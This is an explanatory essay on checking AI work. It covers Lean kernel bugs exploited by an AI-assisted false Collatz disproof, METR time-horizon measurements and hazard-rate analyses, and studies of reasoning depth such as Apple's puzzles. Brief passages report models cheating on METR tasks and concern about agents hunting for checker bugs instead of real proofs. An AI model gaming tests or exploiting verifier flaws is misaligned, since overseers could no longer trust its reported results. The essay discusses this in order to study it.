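A checker is a program, and one bug in it can undermine every proof it accepts. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof, made with the help of AI, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted the proof, although it was invalid. De Moura (2026) reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the file exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel, and that Lean's developers fixed the bug within an hour of receiving a short demonstration of it. The file also passed a week-old version of nanoda because of an unrelated bug in that checker.

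Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, takes this as a reason to doubt the value of independent checkers, and knows of no case in which one caught a false proof that the main kernel had accepted. De Moura replies that the false proof in this case needed two different bugs at once, and that an up-to-date version of nanoda would have rejected it. Both points are fair. Two checkers are much harder to fool than one only if their bugs are unrelated, and an AI system can search for bugs that together get a false proof past both.

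Lean's developers have since applied the method to the proof checker itself. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude, under close supervision, wrote a checker called con-leche and a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, assuming standard set theory is consistent. The software that turns con-leche into a running program could still contain bugs, so the developers also translated con-leche into another programming language and proved that the translation follows the same procedure. Breitner, who led the work, wanted to guard against AI agents that look for a bug in the checker instead of a proof, but had not seen an agent do so without being asked (*Riemann con leche*, 2026).

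Checking every step can also take a lot of computing time. A week before Alpöge's release, the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) drew attention to another Lean project, which confirmed the Riemann hypothesis only for zeros up to a height of 100 million. That project ran to 240 million lines and took more than 240,000 processor hours to build, or about 27 years on one processor. Alpöge's proof covers all heights and is a fourteenth as long.

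### What a checked proof leaves open

A perfect checker is of little use if the statement is wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example from Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean uses a number type that includes zero. The statement compiles but is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice this mistake when nobody could prove the statement. A misstatement that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because the checker accepts the proof and the mistake can go unnoticed.

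Even finding out what the code states can take a lot of work. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of the 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. A recent Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Kevin Buzzard, who runs the Xena blog, had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions.

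A Lean proof also doesn't show that the written argument accompanying it is sound. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, with its Lean version. They found that the two arguments do not correspond, though the Lean proof still establishes its own theorem. Rubinstein is trying to write a readable account of the Riemann proof, but a 265-page draft from two days after the release still rests on thirteen statements that it does not fully prove.

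Many tasks have no quick way to check the whole output. A program can make one pass through a delivery route to confirm that it visits every stop and is 900 kilometers long, but there is no known way to confirm as quickly that no shorter route exists. For a marketing plan or a meeting summary, nobody can write down in advance exactly what would make it right. Software can often check parts of such work, such as whether the figures add up or whether a booking in the database matches the customer's request, and these parts are worth checking in full. For the rest, a tester has to rely on samples, debate or careful reading.

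A proof that a program gives correct answers also doesn't show how long the program takes to run. For example, someone could have proved that Git's slow function for removing duplicates was correct. A proof can rule out such slowness only if the specification limits the number of steps as well as describing the answer. If the specification allows at most 20 × n steps to remove duplicates from n items, a function that compares every item with every other will exceed the limit for large n, and a sound checker will reject any supposed proof that the function meets the specification.

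## Whether the chance of failure changes as a task goes on

Explanations of why long tasks fail disagree about the *hazard rate*, the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. If errors accumulate only because there are more steps, the hazard rate is constant. It rises if small slips in an agent's context or files make later steps harder, and it could fall if, for example, most failures come from misunderstanding the task at the start. A tester who has results only from short tasks needs to know which is true, because long tasks are riskier than those results suggest if the rate rises and safer if it falls.

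### How METR measures time horizons

Most of the evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mainly in software. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. The longest take many hours. For most tasks, skilled professionals attempted the work, and the average time of their successful attempts became the task's length. (The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves.) They then ran each AI agent about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to the results:

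success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the formula gives one half, so h is the agent's 50% *time horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

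For a success rate of 80%, (t / h)^β has to equal 1/4, so

80% horizon = h / 4^(1/β)

With β = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists GPT-5's horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, so the first is more than five times as long as the second. The gap is this wide because the success rate declines gradually as tasks get longer. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

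### Where the measurements stand in late 2026

METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its enlarged suite, Time Horizon 1.1, had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR calls any estimate above 16 hours unreliable. Estimates also depend on how METR treats runs in which the model cheated. In June, METR put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11 hours if those runs counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

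On November 20, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, because few people will spend weeks on a task just to be timed. Faisal also cites a finding from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) that the company's models do less well on work OpenAI staff assign than on METR's original tasks.

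The trend is better established than the length of any one horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied how human times were treated and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. However, a systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR (2026) also describes a statistical correction that lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

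### A constant hazard and its half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. Suppose that an agent has the same small chance of failing in every minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long a person would need. This is the formula pⁿ with human minutes in place of steps. Success then decays like a radioactive material, and the 50% horizon, T₅₀, is the half-life:

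success rate = (1/2)^(t / T₅₀)

An agent that completes a day's work half the time completes two days' work a quarter of the time. In general, doubling the length of the task squares the success rate. To find the 80% horizon, set the success rate to 0.8 and take logarithms:

T₈₀ / T₅₀ = ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32

The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon, because three stretches in a row, each with an 80% chance of success, have a combined chance of 0.8³ = 0.512, or roughly one half. By the same calculation, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

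METR measured time horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, of 59 minutes at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at 80%. The constant-hazard model predicts 19 minutes at 80%, which Ord considered within the margin of error. But Kwa and colleagues found ratios of four to six between the 50% and 80% horizons, all above the predicted three, so noise in one model's results doesn't fully explain the difference.

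People's results were further from the prediction. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they would have completed 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the figures may combine results from people of different ability.

### The Weibull curve and Ord's change of mind

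In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with the *Weibull* curve, which engineers use to study how machines wear out:

success rate = exp(−(t / s)^k)

The number s sets the time scale. The hazard at time t is proportional to t^(k − 1), so the *shape parameter* k determines how the hazard changes over time. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's. If k is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for an aging machine. If k is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second than it was in the first.

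Hamilton's estimate of k was below 1 for every model. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, puts the typical value at about 0.6, against 0.37 for people. Newer models had a lower hazard throughout, but k had hardly changed over the years. The values imply very different success rates away from the 50% horizon:

| k | 80% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | 99% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | Success on tasks eight times the 50% horizon |
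|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/69 | 0.4% |
| 0.6 | 1/7 | 1/1,160 | 9% |
| 0.37 | 1/21 | 1/93,000 | 22% |

The last figure agrees with people's results on 12-hour tasks, which are eight times their 50% horizon.

In February, Ord gave up the assumption of a constant hazard. The Weibull curve's extra parameter, k, was significantly below 1 for every model, which means that the chance of failure per unit of time falls as a task goes on. The better fit alone would not have been decisive, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. Ord remained cautious about very reliable work. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long, but hardly any data exist at that end, so nobody can tell which curve is right.

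### How steady risks can look like falling ones

A declining curve across tasks does not show that the hazard declines within a task, because METR compares one-hour tasks with different tasks that take eight hours. Tasks of the same length also vary in difficulty.

Suppose that half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The hazard stays constant within each task.

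| Length of task | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 50% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 25% | 55% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 6% | 38% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 0.4% | 25% |

The agent's chance of failing is 8% per hour on every easy task and 50% per hour on every hard one, throughout the task. If the last column described a single kind of task, the chance would instead fall from 29% in the first hour to 9% in the eighth, given that the agent had got that far. The average curve flattens because the agent fails nearly all the long hard tasks, so almost every success on long tasks is on an easy one. A Weibull curve through the one-hour and eight-hour averages has a k of 0.67, close to the values that persuaded Ord.

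Ord had warned of this effect in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that if β in METR's curve is 1 or less, some mixture of constant-hazard tasks produces exactly that curve. So does some mixture of tasks whose hazard rises, however steeply. In Zhao's model, the curve sets only a lower limit on the k of individual tasks, so even a perfect measurement of the curve can't rule out a rising hazard. Zhao also simulated tasks with a constant hazard and varying difficulty, and a Weibull curve fitted to the results had a k of 0.53.

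METR's data show clearly that tasks vary in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If all these tasks had been equally hard, GPT-5 would have had mixed results on nearly all of them.

### What a second run adds

METR runs each agent on the same task several times, and Zhao uses the repeats to recover what the curve has lost. In the example above, an agent succeeds on 84% of easy two-hour tasks and 25% of hard ones. The chance that two separate runs of the same task both succeed is

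(0.84² + 0.25²) / 2 ≈ 38%

If the hazard is constant, two runs of a two-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a similar four-hour task. This holds for easy and hard tasks alike, so even in a mixture of the two, the average chance that both two-hour runs succeed is exactly the average success rate at four hours.

If the hazard rises, a task does not have to be twice as long to carry twice the risk, because the added minutes are more dangerous than the earlier ones. If it falls, the task has to be more than twice as long. For a Weibull curve, let z stand for the difficulty of a particular task. Squaring the success rate gives

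exp(−z × t^k)² = exp(−2z × t^k) = exp(−z × (2^(1/k) × t)^k)

Two successes at length t are therefore exactly as likely as one success at length 2^(1/k) × t, whatever the value of z.

| Hazard within a task | k | Length at which one success is as likely as two |
|---|---|---|
| falling | 0.6 | 3.2 times |
| constant | 1 | 2 times |
| rising | 2 | 1.4 times |

METR's figures for GPT-5 allow a rough estimate. If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the third of tasks with mixed results, two runs would both succeed on 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/4, or about 42%, of tasks near the 50% horizon. With a constant hazard, the success rate would fall to that level at twice the 50% horizon. A curve through GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons reaches it at about three and a half hours, only 1.5 times the 50% horizon, which suggests that the hazard rises as a task goes on.

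### What the repeated runs show

Zhao made the full calculation on two public releases of METR's data, with 170 and 228 tasks. The releases share 155 tasks, so the second does not independently confirm the first. In the main analyses, no model's 95% interval lay entirely on the side of a falling hazard. Zhao describes this as a failure to find a decline, which is weaker than evidence that there is none.

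For the five strongest models in the older release, the results point to a rising hazard. The table uses Zhao's estimates to calculate how many times longer a task must be for one success on it to be as likely as two successes on tasks of the original length. With a constant hazard, the value would be 2.

| Model | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.30 | 1.15 to 1.70 |
| o3 | 1.31 | 1.13 to 1.70 |
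| GPT-5 | 1.23 | 1.09 to 1.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.35 | 1.12 to 1.73 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 1.18 | 1.02 to 1.52 |

Zhao also cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, which found that requiring four successes in a row instead of one made the 50% horizon about 2.3 times shorter, averaged over models. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter.

Results from the newer release are less consistent. When Zhao used all pairs of runs on all eligible tasks, the intervals for nine of the ten strongest models indicated a rising chance of failure. None of the ten did when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had timed, and none of six did when Zhao kept only the tasks with estimated times. This may be partly because smaller sets of tasks give wider intervals. Zhao suggests that errors in the human times or differences between the kinds of task could also be responsible, but has not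 identified the cause. METR's November suite relies mostly on estimated times, so longer tasks alone will not settle the question.

### What the method has to assume

Repeated runs of the same task must be independent of one another. If ten runs start together and a server fault ruins all of them, they agree for a reason unrelated to the task, which makes the hazard appear to rise. The table therefore compares only runs from different batches, at least an hour apart, although this would not remove a fault that affected every batch. The choice of which tasks to repeat must not distort the sample either. If testers are more likely to repeat long tasks when they are hard, the remaining mix of tasks changes with length, and the matching rule can fail.

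Zhao also assumes that METR's curve has the right general form. The Weibull form within each task matters less. Even without it, an interval below 2 is evidence against a hazard that is constant or falling on average, if the other assumptions hold.

The hardest assumption to defend is that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Suppose every task has a constant hazard, but the eight-hour tasks have a higher hazard than the one-hour tasks, perhaps because test designers picked long tasks for their difficulty. The success rate then falls faster with length than it would within any one task, and the calculation shows a rising hazard even though the hazard within each task is constant.

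Human time is an uneven measure of difficulty. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks hardly get harder for AI systems as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes, although difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Improving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. This can happen even if each agent's hazard stays constant during a task.

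Zhao writes that the result could mean either that errors compound as an agent works or that the difficulty of tasks grows faster than the time people need to do them. The first explanation assumes that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of an eight-hour task. METR's data can't be used to check this because they don't include the same task at two lengths. The running-total experiment did vary the length of a single task, and accuracy per turn fell in models that answered immediately but not in models that reasoned first.

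On this evidence, Ord's reason for abandoning a constant hazard no longer holds, because tasks of mixed difficulty would produce the same curves. The evidence for a rising hazard is suggestive at best, and it concerns models that developers have since replaced.

### What each answer would mean for a tester

Take one kind of task on which an agent succeeds 90% of the time when the task takes an hour. What happens when the same task grows to eight hours depends almost entirely on k:

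| Hazard within the task | Success at eight hours |
|---|---|
| falling (k = 0.6) | 69% |
| constant (k = 1) | 43% |
| rising (k = 2) | 0.1% |

If the hazard is constant, evaluators can estimate success on long tasks by multiplying success rates from short ones. If the hazard falls, this method underestimates the agent on long tasks, and a buyer might reject a useful system. A rising hazard is more dangerous, because an agent can seem reliable in a short test and still fail nearly every long job.

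The errors go the other way when someone starts from a measured 50% horizon and estimates how short a task must be for near-certain success. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours on one kind of task, its 99% horizon is about 35 minutes with a constant hazard, two minutes if k is 0.6, and nearly five hours if k is 2. A company that needs 99% reliability should measure it directly on tasks of the length it plans to use.

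Variation between tasks can mislead a tester even if each task's hazard is constant. In the mixture of easy and hard tasks, the average success rate at one hour is 71%. A tester who assumed that every task had the same constant hazard would predict 0.71⁸, or about 6%, at eight hours, but the true average is 25%. Running each short task several times would largely avoid this mistake, because the tester could extrapolate the easy and hard tasks separately and then average the results.

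The fitted curve is useful for predicting how an agent will do on new tasks like METR's, within the range of lengths that METR tested, whatever the cause of the decline. A company cannot use it to answer a question about one particular job, such as whether an agent that can reconcile one month of accounts can also reconcile a year.

An experiment could test whether the hazard changes by running the same task at several lengths, many times at each. Zhao proposes *nested prefixes*, in which the short version is the beginning of the long one. If an agent completes the one-month version 90% of the time and the hazard is constant, it should complete the two-month version 81% of the time. A clearly lower rate would suggest that the hazard rises, and a clearly higher rate that it falls. This method doesn't require comparing different tasks or knowing how long people take. The months have to depend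 on each other, for example because each opens with the previous month's closing balance.

The rate could also be lower because the second month's accounts are harder than the first's. To check, the tester can start some runs at the second month with correct books and an empty context. If the agent fails just as often in these runs, the second month is harder. If it fails less often, something carried over from the first month, either in the books or in its context, is causing the extra failures. Zhao also suggests planting errors, which would show whether an agent repairs an early mistake or makes more because of it.

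## Whether failures on deeper problems come from the model or from the test

Testers can avoid comparing unlike tasks by running one kind of task at several lengths. But if accuracy falls to zero as the task gets longer, the cause may still be a fault in the test, such as a reply limit too short for a correct answer. Researchers have run such tests since at least 2022, and in June 2025 a paper from Apple started a public argument about what these tests measure.

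### The compositionality gap

In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues asked GPT-3 family models questions, many about celebrities, that required two facts. For example, to say when the author of a book was born, a model needs the author's name and then that person's birth year. The models often failed the combined question even when they answered both parts correctly separately. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the *compositionality gap* as the share of examples in which this happens.

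Suppose a model can correctly give both facts needed for 80 of 100 combined questions but answers only 50 of those 80 correctly. The gap is 30% of all the questions, and a test of single facts would miss all 30 failures. The 2025 paper found the gap again in newer models, including Llama 3, on a wider range of tasks, such as adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. Its main prompts showed only inputs and final answers, so the models had no written intermediate step to work from.

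### Multiplication as a chain of small steps

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) moved from two-step problems to problems with many steps. They drew each problem as a *computation graph*, a diagram with a point for every number calculated on the way to the answer and arrows leading to each point from the numbers it depends on. The length of the longest chain of arrows is the problem's reasoning depth. To multiply 7 by 49, a person works out 7 × 9 = 63, writes 3 and carries 6, then adds the 6 to 7 × 4 = 28 to get 34. Each further digit lengthens the chain because it may need the previous carry.

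GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger problems. After training on about 1.8 million multiplications, GPT-3 was almost perfect on sizes it had seen but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included every intermediate step. Graphs of the calculation steps made it possible to separate wrong calculations from correct calculations on numbers that were already wrong. Correct calculations on wrong numbers were usually more common, so most of the wrong results came from earlier errors.

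Dziri and colleagues argued that such failures may be inherent in transformers, the design behind most language models. In their proof for repeated steps, each step goes wrong with probability ε, and a wrong result returns to the right track with probability at most c. As the number of steps grows, the bound on the success rate falls toward

c / (c + ε)

This is the same formula as Miranda's for models that recover from errors, which gave a limit of 98% for a 1% error rate and a 50% chance of recovery. If the chance of recovery, c, is only 0.1% at the same error rate, the limit is 9%. The proof predicts failure only for models that rarely repair a mistake. That assumption was more reasonable in 2023 than it is for models that check their own work.

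Later models also got further before failing. Hou, Zhou and colleagues found in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) that Gemini 2.5 Pro, without tools, could add two 344-digit numbers correctly about half the time. Addition is easier than multiplication, but it can also require carrying through a long chain of digits. GPT-4's trouble with three-digit multiplication was therefore a poor guide to how long a chain later models could handle.

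### Apple's four puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used puzzles that a tester can enlarge without changing the rules:

| Puzzle | Goal | What N counts | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | move a stack to another peg without putting a larger disk on a smaller one | disks | 2ᴺ − 1 |
| Checkers Jumping | swap two rows of pieces | pieces on each side | (N + 1)² − 1 |
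| River Crossing | ferry actors and their agents over a river, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | actor–agent pairs | 11 for N = 3, then roughly in proportion to N |
| Blocks World | restack blocks in a new order | blocks | roughly in proportion to N |

The study mainly compared models that reason before answering with versions of the same models that do not. The pairs were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Some tests also included OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model had 25 attempts at each size. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and a simulator checked every move. A solution longer than the minimum still counted, but a single wrong move made the attempt a failure.

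On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and they wrote less. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, every model scored zero or close to it. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks in Tower of Hanoi (127 or 255 moves), at about four pieces a side in Checkers Jumping (24 moves) and at three pairs in River Crossing (11 moves). They reasoned at greater length as the puzzles grew, but started to reason less near the size where their accuracy collapsed, although most replies were well below the length limit.

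Shojaee and colleagues also gave the models a method for solving two of the puzzles, but performance still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. This is striking for Tower of Hanoi, where the method determines every move. For Checkers Jumping, the method was a search by trial and error, and the model still had to find out which moves led to a dead end, so that result is weaker evidence about whether models can follow instructions.

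### A steady error rate can also look like a collapse

An extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves in Tower of Hanoi. If a model has the same small chance of error at every move, an extra disk therefore roughly squares its success rate. DeepSeek R1 solved 18.2% of the puzzles with eight disks, which corresponds to an accuracy of 99.33% per move. At that accuracy, the success rates would be:

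| Disks | Moves | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 66% |
| 7 | 127 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

R1's collapse at nine disks therefore needs no special explanation, because a model with a true success rate of 3% has a 43% chance of failing all 25 attempts. A graph of success rate against the number of disks shows a sudden drop, even though the model is no worse at the ninth disk than at the sixth.

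Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks, yet made more than 100 correct moves with 10, which does not fit a steady error rate. The shortest solution for 12 disks starts by moving the top ten disks to the third peg, so its first 1,023 moves are the same as the ten-disk solution. If the model was following the shortest solution, the early moves were no harder with 12 disks, so the size of the whole puzzle must have affected how it handled them. However, the point of the first mistake varies widely from run to run, so 25 attempts per size are only weak evidence of this.

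### Which objections held up

The best-known reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), appeared the same month and argued that the collapse came mainly from the design of the experiment. Lawsen credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing.

The objection about River Crossing was right. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, so a model that pointed this out would have scored zero. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped these cases. Their conclusion about the puzzle still holds, because the models were already failing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

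Lawsen's objection about output limits was right only for the largest towers. At about 10 tokens per move, the solution for 12 disks takes 41,000 tokens, which fits within the limit of 64,000, but the one for 13 disks takes 82,000. The revised paper leaves out towers of more than 12 disks. But the models' accuracy collapsed at eight or nine disks, where a full list of moves takes only 2,600 to 5,100 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models stop early because they misjudge their own limits, citing a reply that broke off "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early can't explain most of the failures on eight disks, because it would leave a list that was correct but incomplete, and Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255.

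Some critics blamed the failures on the random choice of tokens, since a tiny chance of picking a wrong token adds up over thousands of tokens. Shojaee and colleagues tested this by having R1 always pick the most likely token. It then collapsed at eight disks instead of nine, so random choice was not the main cause. The test doesn't rule out small errors in how the model calculates each token's probability.

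Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of a list of the 32,767 moves. Nearly all the programs were right, and they took fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. This shows that the models knew the method. However, the same program solves the puzzle for 3 disks or 30, so adding disks no longer makes the task deeper. The program is enough for someone who only wants the puzzle solved, but it is little evidence of whether a model can carry out 255 dependent steps unaided.

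In a smaller objection, Lawsen says the Blocks World prompt asked for the minimum number of moves, although the simulator accepted any valid sequence, which is much easier to find. The revised paper prints the prompt without the word "minimum".

### Planning and execution

Sinha and colleagues offer a different explanation, which separates *planning* (deciding what steps to take) from *execution* (carrying them out). The models in Apple's experiment followed the right plan for many moves before going wrong, so Sinha and colleagues conclude that the models failed at execution rather than planning.

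This is convincing for Tower of Hanoi. In the running-total experiment, where the researchers supplied the plan, R1 managed a little over 100 steps in a single reply. In Apple's tests, it was failing most attempts by the time the solution required 255 moves. GPT-4.1 mini later solved the puzzle with 20 disks when each call handled a single move and a vote decided the answer. These results suggest that the individual moves are easy and that the models fail because the solution is long.

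Execution errors cannot explain the failures on River Crossing, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could get through 100 moves of Tower of Hanoi, but it made its first mistake in River Crossing after about four moves, when errors that build up with length have hardly started. The difficulty lies in planning, because a solver has to look ahead for a sequence of moves that never leaves a forbidden combination of people together. Shojaee and colleagues also suggest that large versions of this puzzle are rare on the web, so models may have seen few of them in training.

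The two puzzles show why the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty across tasks. A tester can use it to compare eight disks with nine, but a model that handles 100 moves of one puzzle may fail at 11 moves of another.

### What theory says about composition

A mathematical result gives reason to expect something like the compositionality gap. A transformer processes text in layers, and in each layer an operation called attention lets every position in the text collect information from other positions. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proved that a single layer can't reliably combine two facts drawn from long enough lists.

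One example prompt lists the mothers of n people and the professions of n people, then asks for the profession of John's mother. In the proof, three people represent the layer. Grace has the list of mothers, Faye has the list of professions, and Xavier has to answer the question. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier a message, but they can't talk to each other.

Grace only has to send one name, say Helen. Faye doesn't know Xavier needs Helen's profession, so she has to send the whole list. If there are n possible professions, there are nⁿ possible lists, and it takes n × log₂(n) bits to tell them apart. If Faye sends fewer bits, at least two lists produce the same message. Those lists differ in somebody's profession, and if that person is John's mother, Xavier can only guess.

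Attention limits the message in a similar way. A layer contains H parallel units called heads, and each one condenses Faye's part of the text into d + 1 numbers of p bits. Those numbers can depend on John, who appears in the question, but not on Helen, whom the layer has yet to find. Errors are therefore unavoidable if

n × log₂(n) > H × (d + 1) × p

A small layer with 8 heads, 64 numbers per head and 16 bits per number can pass on 8 × 65 × 16 = 8,320 bits, counting one extra number per head. A list of 1,000 professions needs about 9,966 bits. The layer will therefore answer at least 5.5% of questions about random lists of this length wrongly, according to Peng and colleagues' formula.

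Writing out the intermediate step removes this obstacle. Once the model has written "John's mother is Helen", the name is part of the text, and the layer can look up Helen's profession directly. It is as if Xavier could tell Faye the name and get back a single profession, which takes about 10 bits instead of 9,966. A longer chain of facts needs more written steps. Peng and colleagues proved that for some long chains, the number of steps one layer needs grows at least in proportion to the square root of n / (H × d × p). A tester who limits how much a model can write may therefore also limit how deep a problem the model can solve.

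Real models have many layers, and each one allows another round of messages. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the argument to several layers and shows that a long enough chain of compositions is still hard. Peng and colleagues also have a result for any fixed number of layers that depends on an unproved but widely accepted conjecture about computer memory. That result doesn't establish how large a problem has to be before a model fails, and they call such complexity results "mere warnings".

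This theory fits models that must answer immediately, but it doesn't explain the collapse in Tower of Hanoi, where the models wrote out every move and so had the result of each step available when working on the next.

### The same operation, repeated

Zhao could not tell from METR's data whether the chance of failure was rising or the tasks were harder. Zhao points to three experiments that address the question more directly, by scoring errors at each step or varying the length of one task: the running-total experiment, Serval's ledger task and the study by Hou and colleagues.

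Hou and colleagues gave models strings of increasing length and turned off all tools. In one task, the model replaced each letter with the next one in a 13-letter alphabet. In another, it added two whole numbers. The table gives the length at which each model got half of its answers entirely right:

| Model | Letters replaced | Digits in each number added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 167 | not tested |
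| Grok 4 | 55 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 344 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16 | 244 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 79 |

Grok 4 lasted more than three times as long as Claude 4 Sonnet on letters, but less than a third as long on addition. A single number for how many steps a model can handle would therefore be misleading.

The researchers compared 19 combinations of model and task with the formula pⁿ, and in every one accuracy fell faster than the formula predicts. If errors were independent, a model with 50% accuracy at some length would have 71% at half that length and 25% at twice that length. At those lengths, the researchers' fitted formula gives 73% and 18% for the shallowest of the 19 curves, and 89% and practically zero for the steepest. A mixture of easy and hard problems can't explain the faster drop, because mixing makes a curve flatter.

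A further experiment supports this. If errors are independent, splitting a task in two doesn't change the overall success rate, since two halves that each succeed at a rate of pⁿᐟ² have a combined rate of pⁿ. But when Hou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro split a symbol-multiplication task and join the results, the length at which it succeeded half the time rose from about 80 symbols to 136 with two parts and 155 with three. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash lost much of the benefit because it made mistakes when joining the parts.

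However, the letter task has a depth of one. Each letter depends only on the letter above it, so by the rules of the task, no error can pass from one position to the next. Accuracy still collapsed, so a steep fall alone is not evidence of trouble with depth. The researchers also put ten problems in each prompt, so every extra letter per problem made the reply ten letters longer. The replies were far below the models' limits, but longer text can reduce accuracy well before it reaches a limit.

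The models in the table all date from 2025. Current models can probably handle longer problems, since GPT-6 Astra can finish software tasks that take a person about a working week. But those tasks allow tools and differ in more than length, so they can't show whether accuracy on a single task still falls faster than pⁿ as the task gets longer.

### What else can produce a falling curve

At least five other causes can make a model seem to have a depth limit, and each leaves its own signs:

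| Cause | What the results look like |
|---|---|
| output budget | failed replies break off or abbreviate, but contain no wrong step |
| context length | accuracy falls as much when irrelevant text takes the place of extra steps |
| harder individual steps | late steps fail even from a correct starting point |
| invalid instances | every model scores zero from the same size onward |
| memorized solutions | accuracy drops at the same depth when the names or rules change |

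Serval's ledger task is an example of steps that get harder. Qwen3-8B had to number 400 records and flag any code that had appeared before. Its rate of first errors in spotting repeats rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. But Serval had placed repeats at distances of 5, 40, 150 and 300 records, and a repeat at a distance of 300 can't occur before record 300. At distances of 5 and 40, the model missed 7 of 120 repeats in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second, so it had not become worse at spotting those repeats.

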